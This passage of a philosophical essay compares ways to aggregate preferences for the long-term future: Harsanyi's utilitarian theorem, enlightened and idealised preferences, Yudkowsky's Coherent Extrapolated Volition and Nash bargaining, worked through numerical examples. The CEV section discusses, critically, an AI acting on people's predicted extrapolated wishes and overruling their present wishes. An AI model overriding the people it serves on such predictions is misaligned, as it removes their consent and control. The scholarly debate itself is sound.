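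Perhaps society shouldn't respect every unanimous preference. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that agreement carries no weight when people have conflicting reasons for it. He imagines a small, poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect foreign goods and people to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing anything important. Everyone could be rational, but at least one group is likely to get the opposite of what it hoped for.

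In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) restrict the Pareto principle to choices where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of individual beliefs. This separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about tastes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) write in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that "tastes cannot be wrong", but that incompatible beliefs suggest somebody is mistaken.

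Even people who agree on the probabilities can be badly wrong if each has only part of the evidence. We can adapt a numerical example from Mongin and Pivato to show this. Two scientists start with a 49% chance that a planet is too hot, a 2% chance that it is habitable and a 49% chance that it is too cold. One then learns that it isn't too cold, and the other that it isn't too hot. Each now thinks there is about a 96% chance that the planet is uninhabitable, so they agree not to send settlers. If they had shared what they learned, they would have known that it is habitable. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle already knows enough to pool such information.

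Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports a sum of enlightened preferences much better than a sum of the preferences people have now. If people share all the relevant information and agree on the odds, the duellists no longer both expect to win, and the scientists no longer overlook a habitable planet. The Pareto principle can then apply to all their preferences without producing these contradictions.

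People who share all their information may still disagree, though, if they started with different probabilities. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows it, and so on. To use the theorem, a utilitarian has to assume that an enlightened person also interprets the evidence correctly, and that there is a definite answer to what that person would want.

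Moral beliefs are harder still. If the dissenter in the worked choice believes wild-animal suffering is terrible and the 49 believe it doesn't matter, learning more facts may not change anyone's mind, and the sum will still count their moral beliefs as if they were tastes.

### Preferences that Harsanyi left out

Harsanyi wanted to add up only people's true preferences, which are much the same as enlightened preferences. His essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), distinguishes these from manifest preferences, which show in a person's behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm enough mind.

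He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are true preferences. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help them hurt another.

Without this exclusion, summing preferences can justify cruelty. If 99 people would each gain 1 point from watching a victim who loses 50, the spectacle would raise the total by 49 points. More information may not help, since a sadist might enjoy the spectacle even more after learning exactly how much the victim suffers.

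The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin worried about a much larger group, which he called external preferences. These concern what other people have or do, while personal preferences concern what you have or do yourself. Suppose people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers. Counting their preferences gives swimmers the benefit of the admirers' support on top of the swimmers' own, which Dworkin considered a form of double counting. External preferences can also be hostile. In an example from Sen and Williams, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B shouldn't read it. They doubt that his stronger wish should matter more, because it concerns her reading and not his. They add that protecting choices like hers can conflict even with preferences that everyone shares.

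In the worked example, excluding all external preferences would leave all 100 people indifferent. The dissenter wants to prevent suffering among animals on distant planets, and the 49 want nature to exist in places they will never visit. Much of what people want for the long-term future concerns lives other than their own, so a process that ignored external preferences would have few preferences left to consider.

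Harsanyi's narrower exclusion would not change the choice in the worked example, but it conflicts with deep democracy as John defines it, because a malicious person's entire value function includes their malice. John could hope that people lose such wishes on reflection, or that others will demand too much in return for satisfying them, but neither is certain. He could instead accept the exclusion, but somebody would then have to decide which values are antisocial, and people disagree about this. One person may regard a wish to see criminals suffer as cruel, and another as a demand for justice. The process is less democratic if its designers decide in advance, but if they let everyone vote, they have to decide whether to count the votes of the malicious.

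Excluding malicious preferences also limits the Pareto principle. Suppose someone wants us to deface a dead rival's grave in secret, and nobody else cares either way. If the principle covers all preferences, we should deface the grave. Harsanyi would have to remove the malicious preference before applying the principle, so he needs a separate argument for removing it.

### What the numbers measure

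Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that even if Harsanyi has shown that social value is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, these utilities may not measure well-being. They describe how people rank gambles. Someone who prefers A to B may refuse to risk B for a chance of A because B is almost as good for them, or because they dislike risk.

The difference can change which option wins. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The 49 people who give B a utility of 0.99 then have a well-being of 0.99², or about 0.98, and the dissenter, who gives it 0.9, has a well-being of 0.81. On the ten-point scale, leaving out the indifferent people, B's total well-being is about 488.3, less than A's 490. Adding up utilities instead gives B 494.1, so B wins.

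Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism. If utility is the square root of well-being, Harsanyi's sum gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, as prioritarianism does. The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. If a good life for certain is better for you than a gamble with the same expected well-being, then society should prefer an equal distribution of well-being to an unequal one with the same total. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi also needs to assume that a prospect's value for a person equals its expected well-being. On that assumption, staking all your well-being on a fair game of double or quits would be no worse for you than keeping what you have, which is hard to believe at first sight.

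Harsanyi dismissed the objection. He thought that Sen would make the same choices as a utilitarian while refusing to use the name, and called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She compares well-being to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. She suggests that "twice as much well-being" was similarly unclear before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague term a precise meaning rather than confusing utility with some other quantity. Utilitarianism is then true in that sense, at least if his premises are right and we allow unequal weights.

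Sen could reply that we can tell by introspection how large the gaps in well-being are, without thinking about gambles. Greaves doubts that introspection can give a word a precise meaning when nothing else does. Mongin and Pivato, who are less committed, think that further axioms could justify treating these utilities as measures of well-being. They also think that some critics move too quickly from saying that the utilities might not measure well-being to saying that they don't.

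Harsanyi may not have made a mistake, if Greaves's defence is right, but the designers of a democratic process then have more responsibility. If the meaning of "how much" was never settled, they have to define it, and in this example their definition determines whether nature spreads with or without its suffering.

### How much each person counts

Greaves accepts a different criticism, that Harsanyi's theorem leads at most to a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi's premises require the weights to be positive but not necessarily equal. In the first version of the worked choice, B wins only if the dissenter's gain of 9 outweighs the others' total loss of 98. This requires giving the dissenter about 11 times the weight of each other person, which the three premises allow. A democratic process could therefore satisfy all three premises and match any one of infinitely many weighted sums,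 of which enlightened preference utilitarianism is the one with equal weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. Given the rest of the theorem, everyone must then have the same utility function. But to use the principle, we have to know when two people are equally well off. Harsanyi argued that anyone who makes consistent social choices acts as if they had compared people's gains, just as a consistent gambler acts as if they had assigned probabilities. But two planners can both be consistent in this way and still disagree about how much the dissenter should count.

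Another method, used in the worked example, is to rescale scores so that everyone who has a preference has the same lowest score, for their worst option, and the same highest score, for their best. *Bayesian social aggregation* mentions a 2021 theorem by Florian Brandl that supports summing utilities rescaled in this way to run from 0 to 1.

This method's result can depend on which options are on the list. In the version where the 49 give B 9.9, B beats A by 494.1 to 490, and C gets only 10. If we remove C and rescale the scores, the 49 give A 10 and B 0, while the dissenter gives A 0 and B 10. A now wins by 490 to 10, although nobody's preferences have changed.

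Adding an option can have just as large an effect. If hedonium is added to the list, someone who thinks it is 10<sup>20</sup> times as valuable as anything else has to give both A and B a score of almost 0. That person then has practically no influence on the choice between nature with suffering and nature without it, even if they care about that choice as much as anyone.

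## Coherent extrapolated volition and the problem of idealised preferences

Anyone who builds a machine to maximise Harsanyi's sum of informed preferences needs a way to work out what those preferences are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on those wishes where they agree. He described this as a goal and left aside how to build such an AI.

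Yudkowsky's reasons resemble John's. He thought programmers had no claim to a larger say than anyone else, and he didn't want to give people a motive to fight over an AI's goals. To test the plan, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions, and he thought they would give him the same advice. He couldn't persuade them to consult only people like him, and they couldn't persuade him to consult only Muslims, so both might settle for consulting everyone. But this argument works only on builders who doubt themselves, and Yudkowsky set aside those who just want to own the world.

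### From a decision to a volition

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would also predict what we would want if we had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve. He tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would ask what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, and conclude that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. Harsanyi needed a separate rule to exclude malicious preferences. Here the exclusion depends on Fred's own wish to be better, so a sadist who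 is happy to be a sadist would keep his preferences.

Yudkowsky offered some rough measures of how much to trust a prediction of what you would want. Spread is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to your present self.

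Suppose that, in the worked choice, reflection would lead the 49 nature-lovers to give B, nature without suffering, a higher score. If they would readily agree after watching a film about how wild animals live, the distance is short. If it would take years of study and argument before the change seemed obvious, the distance is medium. If they would find their extrapolated wishes incomprehensible, the distance is long.

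When spread and muddle are too great, the AI is supposed to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

### Agreement instead of a total

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, as long as nobody strongly opposes them. This differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

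Yudkowsky's rule sounds like the utilitarian sum, and the two often give the same result. Suppose that 60 people would each gain 1 point from a policy and 10 would each lose 7. The losses total 70 and the gains 60, so the policy fails under the utilitarian sum, and probably under Yudkowsky's rule too. If the 60 would each gain 2 points instead, the policy passes under the sum by 120 to 70. It might still fail under Yudkowsky's rule, because he wanted opposition to count for more than support. He gave no formula, so we can't calculate how much more.

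Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A utilitarian sum doesn't distinguish between preventing something and bringing it about. In the first version of the worked choice, A, nature as it is, has the highest total. Yudkowsky's AI would find half the group indifferent and one person strongly opposed to a project that would shape many planets. It might well wait, which for now means C, the option with the lowest total.

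The two rules differ further when it is uncertain what people would prefer on reflection. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the 49 would score B at 9.9 after reflection and a 20% chance that they would score it at 6. B's total would be 494.1 or 303, so its expected total is about 456. A utilitarian who has to decide now picks A, which totals 490, even though B probably has the higher total. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep such choices open until people had made up their minds.

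Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky decided that these rules didn't belong in the AI's first version. He came to see extrapolation as a way to ask people what kind of AI, or constitution, they would like instead. If choosing a replacement required nearly everyone's agreement, people might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt, so he thought a large enough majority should be able to rewrite the whole system.

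Coherent extrapolated volition puts minorities in more danger than enlightened preference utilitarianism does, because the latter can sacrifice a minority's interests but must still count them. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and vote to stop counting the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility", but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because he would then be imposing his own morality on everyone. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The most he would allow was an off switch, perhaps held by a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

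A forum post titled *CEV* argues that extrapolation makes agreement harder to find. People disagree more about abstract ideals than about concrete, immediate matters, and asking about the people we wish we were invites abstract answers. The post suggests first finding what humanity agrees on, then extrapolating. But present agreement can rest on mistakes, and looking for agreement first would let the two duellists fight before either learned his real chances.

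### Who counts as the enlightened self

Philosophers had tried to define informed desires long before Yudkowsky. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly reminds themselves of the relevant facts, at appropriate times, without anyone praising or blaming them. Brandt counted desires that would survive this as rational. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear after enough vivid reminders that most dogs are harmless.

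Vivid reminders can also change desires without correcting a mistake. If you kept picturing what happens in everyone's stomach during dinner, you might lose your appetite, but that wouldn't show that wanting dinner was irrational.

In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed self acts as an adviser. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's view drinking them is good for him. The adviser chooses for the actual person because the two may need different things. Someone who knows every language has no use for a dictionary, but would want his ignorant self to have one.

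Lonnie's adviser needs to know only a little medicine, but an adviser deciding which whole life would be best would have to know what every possible life is like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single viewpoint can contain all this knowledge. Part of the experience of living in a traditional Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are like, and an adviser who remembers life as a film star can't experience that ignorance. Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life, forget it, and remember them all at the end, but he doubted that someone who suddenly remembered so many lives would be in a fit state to compare them.

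In a related argument, Connie Rosati claimed in 1995 that people can appreciate some lives only if they have a certain character, and that different lives can require incompatible characters. If we change the idealised adviser enough to appreciate all these lives, it's unclear why the original person should care what the adviser thinks.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the idea that our values depend on what an idealised self would want, but he worries that there are too many idealised selves. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no false claims or bad logic. It is unclear whether her enlightened self would read it. She will think that it opened her eyes if she does, and that she avoided brainwashing if she doesn't. The order in which people learn things might also matter, so two versions of the same person could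 both know everything and still want different things.

The utilitarian sum requires a precise account of what the enlightened self wants. In the worked choice, if one reasonable way of informing the 49 leads them to score B at 9.8 and another leads them to score it at 9.9, A wins in the first case and B in the second. Carlsmith allows that different procedures may still lead to many of the same preferences. For example, hardly any idealised version of an ordinary person would devote their life to eating bricks. But this overlap doesn't help to choose between two options that are almost equally good.

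### Whether reflection brings people together

Differences between people also matter, especially for Yudkowsky's proposal. His AI has little to act on unless people's extrapolated wishes overlap, whereas a sum of preferences can include ones that conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's essay, consider it unlikely, even in fairly good conditions, that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it.

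There are good reasons to expect agreement. Almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, and many moral disputes turn on facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle such factual questions, and each person could use them to simulate millions of years of reflection. Moral views have already moved in the same direction on slavery and the treatment of women, which might mean people tend to agree as they become better educated.

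Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them even if their ultimate goals differ. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, and someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want would both cure diseases today. With enough technology, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people hardly want anything, while the other person might see little value in that.

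In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot can't be far apart after 10 metres, but a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart after 100 miles. If their paths differ by 10 degrees, they will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres and more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

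The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. If good arguments do, people who start with very different views could end up agreeing. Past moral progress might be evidence of such a pull, but Forethought's essay gives other explanations for it. Liberal values might have spread because the societies that held them happened to industrialise first or win wars. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who suffered discrimination also often won change by campaigning for themselves, which chickens in factory farms can't do.

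If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and careful people could converge on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this makes shared beliefs more likely. But the truth might seem so strange that few people want to act on it. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people may prefer not to find out what they ought to do. Others think you can hold a moral belief without caring about it, as people seem to when they accept that they should give more to charity but keep the money.

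If moral realism is false, reflection may not lead people to the same views. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on the view that what is good, for each person, depends on that person's own attitudes after reflection. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If they disagreed, each could think the other's ideal future lacked most of the value it could have had. They might also reflect differently, for instance by giving different weight to simple principles that conflict with their intuitions.

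I think the divergence argument is strongest against using shared wishes to find the very best future, where small disagreements can lead to a large loss of value.

Yudkowsky also had a more modest aim, which he called "emergency first aid". People who disagree about the best possible experience could still all object to an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Enlightened preference utilitarianism can handle disagreement between people, but it has trouble if equally good ways of reflecting lead the same person to different preferences, because it then has no single sum to maximise.

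### When people reject their idealised selves

Idealisation can change the choice in the worked example even if most people's preferences stay the same. Suppose some of the 49 nature-lovers would, with full information, share the dissenter's scores of 0 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. The totals below again leave out the indifferent people.

| Nature-lovers who would change their minds | A: nature as it is | B: nature without suffering | C: no nature spread |
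|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 401 | 10 |
| 8 | 410 | 409 | 90 |
| 9 | 400 | 410 | 100 |
| 44 | 50 | 445 | 450 |

Each change of mind takes 10 points from A and adds 1 to B. After eight changes, A still wins by a point, but after nine, B wins by 410 to 400. A majority vote among the idealised people would still favour A, by 40 to 10. A vote among the actual people would also favour A, by 49 to 1, because the nine haven't yet done the reflection that would change their minds. An AI that chooses B will therefore act against the present wishes of all 49.

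A defender could say that this is still democratic, because the AI is responding to what people want at a deeper level. Representatives sometimes vote against their constituents' wishes for similar reasons. But constituents elect their representatives and can remove one who misjudges them, whereas nobody elected the idealised selves.

Yudkowsky took this objection seriously when humans were making the predictions. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's volition better than Fred does. He thought an AI was different, because humans predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. A better predictor would solve those problems. But by protesting, Fred also withholds his permission, and even if an AI correctly predicts that he would give it after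 years of study, he hasn't given it.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He said the extrapolated result would have no moral authority, and that nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. He also expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, but until then the AI could overrule them.

Many people might never accept what their idealised selves wanted. In an example from Forethought's essay, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer give your partner's interests special weight. Would that change how you spend the money now? Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will often be unmoved even if their reflective selves can explain themselves, and compare such explanations to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Carlsmith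 argues that even if every idealisation procedure led to the same idealised self, that would only be another fact about you, and you would still have to decide whether to follow that self's advice.

The best reply is to let people choose how they are idealised. Yudkowsky's definition suggests this approach, since he wanted the AI to extrapolate people only as they would wish. One person might accept corrections about facts but refuse any change to her religious faith. Another might accept only conclusions he would readily agree with once he heard the reasons. Someone else might choose which of several possible idealised selves to trust, much as a voter picks a representative. The actual person would then have given the idealised self some authority.

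Letting people choose how their own preferences are idealised makes the process more democratic, but they can choose badly. Someone might refuse the information that would change her mind. We could ask which procedure she would choose if she were better informed, but then we would already have to know how to idealise her. Carlsmith thinks that there is no neutral way to avoid this circularity, and that at some point people have to decide which version of themselves to trust.

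Letting people refuse information also undermines the claim that deep democracy and enlightened preference utilitarianism are equivalent. Suppose one of the nine nature-lovers refuses to learn how wild animals live. If the process respects her refusal, only eight people change their scores, and A wins by 410 to 409. A utilitarian who counts what the nature-lover would want with full information chooses B. The dissenter scores A at 0 and B at 9, and so loses 9 points because of the nature-lover's refusal.

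## Nash bargaining: a compromise that is not a sum

In his post, John names bargaining theory as one mechanism meant to capture his democratic ideal. When a reader asked how deep democracy would work, he said he favoured something like Nash bargaining. Everyone would score the possible outcomes on the same scale, and the group would choose the outcome with the highest product of scores instead of the highest sum.

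The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect to gain from a deal when several deals would benefit them both. His answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. If person $i$ has utility $u_i(x)$ under deal $x$ and $d_i$ without a deal, their gain is $u_i(x) - d_i$. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of gains,

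$$N(x) = \big(u_1(x)-d_1\big)\big(u_2(x)-d_2\big)\cdots\big(u_n(x)-d_n\big),$$

among those that leave nobody worse off than they would be without one. Nash wrote about two people, but the formula works for any number.

### Nash's conditions

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The choice of deal can't depend on the unit or zero point of anyone's utility scale, because both are arbitrary. No available deal can be better for both people than the chosen one. If the two people's situations are exactly alike, they must gain equally. And if they would choose a deal from a long list, they must also choose it from any shorter list that includes it, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

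These conditions lead to the deal with the highest product of gains. We can choose units so that each person gains 1 from that deal, which makes 1 the highest possible product. No available deal can then have total gains above 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a deal, and otherwise the original one, would have a product above 1. We can add imaginary deals until the list is symmetric between the two people, without letting any total exceed 2. On this longer list, they must choose a deal that gives them equal gains and leaves no room for improvement, so each gains 1. Removing the imaginary deals can't change the choice, so they also choose the original deal from the original list.

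The condition about shorter lists is the most disputed. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) mentions the objection that removing the best outcome a person could hope for may lower their aspirations, and so change what they settle for.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. A utilitarian would leave the ball with Bill, because he values it at 2 and Jack values it at 1. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which raises the total from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56.

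Suppose we multiply all of Jack's utilities by 11. He now appears to value every object more than Bill does, so a utilitarian who took the numbers at face value would give him all nine. But the product for every deal is also 11 times as large, so the Nash solution stays the same. This is a great advantage if, like Arrow, you doubt that we can compare one person's utility with another's.

### Dividing galaxies

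Maximising a product of positive gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms:

$$\log N(x) = \log\big(u_1(x)-d_1\big) + \dots + \log\big(u_n(x)-d_n\big).$$

The logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a gain doubles. An increase from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as an increase from 50 to 100, which favours people whose gains are small.

Suppose two people divide 100 galaxies and get none if they fail to agree. One gains 2 units of utility per galaxy and the other gains 1. If the first person gets $g$ galaxies, the total utility is

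$$2g + (100-g) = 100 + g,$$

which is highest when that person gets all 100. The product is $2g(100-g)$, which is highest at $g = 50$, so each gets half. The total falls from 200 to 150. Even if the first person gained 1,000 units per galaxy, each would still get half, because the larger number multiplies every possible product equally.

In this example, the Nash solution does not depend on how much more one person cares than the other, although John wanted outcomes to reflect how much people care. The rule does depend on how strongly each person feels about one issue compared with another, so someone can do well on the issues they care most about by giving way on the rest.

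The rule also produces the share of resources that John had in mind for hedonium. Suppose again that one person in 1,000 wants it, everyone else agrees on some other use, and nobody gets anything without a deal. If hedonium gets a share $h$ of the resources, the product is proportional to $h(1-h)^{999}$, which is highest when $h = 1/1000$. That share stays the same even if the enthusiast values hedonium 10<sup>20</sup> times as much.

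But a one-in-a-thousand chance of using everything for hedonium gives the same product, since it leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt notice this when they apply Nash bargaining to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, with the theories as the bargainers. In one example, a donor can't decide between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. The Nash solution can be to split the money, but tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it is equally good by Nash's rule. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. John's promise that every value will have some place in the future therefore needs more than Nash's rule, which may give a value only a chance of a place.

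This preference for mixtures conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the Nash solution cannot be explained as the most preferred outcome of any social ranking that meets the expected-utility conditions.

### The product in the worked choice

Nash bargaining chooses B, nature without suffering, because it has the highest product when scores are measured from 0. A, nature as it is, has a product of 0 because the dissenter scores it 0, and C, no nature, has a product of 0 because the 49 nature-lovers score it 0. The indifferent people's scores multiply every product by the same number, so they don't affect the choice.

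This result is sensitive to whether the lowest score is 0 or 1. John suggested a scale from 1 to 10. If the dissenter gives A a 1 instead of a 0 and all other scores stay the same, A's product is more than 6,000 times B's. Nash's own rule avoids this problem by measuring from the disagreement point, but then someone has to specify that point.

If the group can use different policies on different planets, the product measured from 0 favours a compromise. With B on a fraction $f$ of the planets and A on the rest, it is proportional to

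$$(10-2f)^{49} \times 9f,$$

which is highest at $f = 0.1$. B gets a tenth of the planets, whereas under the utilitarian sum it gets none. The nature-lovers each score this at 9.8 and the dissenter at 0.9. Their total is 481.1, or 8.9 less than if A covered every planet.

A utilitarian could describe this as a weighted sum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which uses bargaining theory to study cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe, notes that if a deal leaves nobody able to do better without someone else doing worse, it maximises some weighted sum of utilities. Here the dissenter must count about 11 times as much as each nature-lover. A, B and every way of dividing the planets between them then have the same weighted total. But this weight comes from the bargain itself and would change with the available options or the disagreement point, whereas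 enlightened preference utilitarianism always weights people equally.

### What happens without a deal

The table shows the Nash solution for several disagreement points, leaving out the 50 indifferent people. In the first row, they would multiply every product by the same number. In the other rows, they can't gain from any deal, so including them would make every product 0. (Nash himself considered only cases in which both people could gain.)

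| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Each nature-lover's score | Dissenter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 0 for everyone | B on 10% of planets, A on the rest | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| A on every planet | A on every planet | 10 | 0 |
| B on every planet | B on every planet | 8 | 9 |
| C on every planet | C on every planet | 0 | 10 |
| Each person controls 2% of planets | B on 2.4% of planets, A on the rest | 9.95 | 0.21 |

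If nature will spread as it is by default, the nature-lovers already have their favourite outcome and block any change. If no nature will spread by default, the dissenter can block all 49 nature-lovers. In the last row, if there is no deal, the dissenter leaves 2% of the planets empty, and the two sides score 9.8 and 0.2. Both do a little better with B on 2.4% of the planets and A on the rest.

A commenter on John's post gave another example, with two worldviews. In one, suffering matters everywhere in proportion to its amount, and in the other, what happens nearby matters most. Measured from the status quo, one option gives them gains of 2 and 10, and a second gives them 4 and 6. The second option wins because the product of its gains is 24, compared with 20 for the first. Measured from the worst possible outcome, the gains are 10,002 and 12 for the first option, and 10,004 and 8 for the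 second. The first option now wins, with a product of about 120,000 compared with 80,000. The options haven't changed, but a difference of 2 in the first worldview's gains barely affects the product when those gains are already about 10,000.

The commenter had found the same sensitivity when trying Nash bargaining in a moral parliament. In this model, delegates represent different moral views and decide how to spend a budget. People who liked the default had disproportionate power, and real bargains were quite rare for plausible defaults. The model fits the description of Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, in which delegates divide money among charitable projects and users choose how confident they are in each view.

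According to the model's documentation, Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, each view spends its share of the budget as it likes if the delegates don't reach a deal. Suppose two delegates have $100 each, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite project. Both like a third project, and each extra dollar given to a project does as much good as the last. Putting all $200 into the third project benefits both only if each thinks a dollar there does more than half as much good as a dollar spent on their favourite. Few projects meet this standard for views with very different priorities.

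In the worked choice, B easily meets this condition, since the nature-lovers score B at 8 and the dissenter scores it at 9. If the two sides were the same size and each controlled half the planets, both would score 5 without a deal, and they would agree to use B everywhere. But the nature-lovers' side is 49 times as large as the dissenter's, so they expect 9.8 without a deal, which is more than the 8 they would get from B.

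Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nothing literally happens if moral theories fail to reach a bargain, so we can choose whichever disagreement point gives sensible results. For people deciding the long-term future, failure might have real consequences, such as a race to control AI. Suppose two groups have 100 points to share, and racing would destroy 20 of them. If one group has a 90% chance of winning what is left, it expects 72 points from a race and the other expects 8. The Nash solution gives each group half of the 20 points they save by not racing, so the stronger group gets 82 and the weaker gets 18. John wanted to give everyone's values equal weight, but a bargain that starts from what would really happen without a deal preserves most of the existing inequality in power. It also gives each side a reason to make threats.

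### Ways to choose a fairer starting point

John admitted that defaults are a problem, especially in large choices with many people, and he expected to have to sacrifice somebody or some desirable property to make the method workable. One of his suggestions was to bargain over everything at once. If you care about wild animals but not hedonium, and I care about the reverse, a deal covering both can give each of us nearly everything we want.

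Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much can be gained by bargaining over several choices together. Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction. She is equally confident in utilitarianism, on which preventing extinction matters most, and commonsense morality, on which not killing matters most. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected score on each view is 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two people die and spends the money on preventing extinction, which scores 9 on each view.

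A single large bargain over every issue is complex. Twenty yes-or-no issues already make over a million possible packages, and people would have to know how strongly they feel about each. Dividing the issues into smaller groups can change the result, so whoever divides them has power over it. A utilitarian, by contrast, can handle unrelated issues one at a time and reach the same answer. The single bargain still needs a disagreement point, although it gives people more chances to find a deal that benefits everyone.

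Another option is a neutral zero, such as each person's worst possible outcome. This would remove the advantage of people who happen to like the status quo, but could let a terrible option that nobody would choose affect the decision. In an example adapted from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a donor gives equal weight to two views, one that counts all animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
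|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the views' lowest scores are 10 and 0. Measured from those scores, eradicating the disease wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, while the other two proposals each get 0. Including the rat experiment lowers the first view's zero point from 10 to −50. Cash then wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585, even though nobody would fund the experiment and both views think cash is at least as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the zero point without any option that is worse than another for some view and better for none. That solves this problem, but one person can still reduce an option's product to 0 by giving it their lowest score, even if a million others love it.

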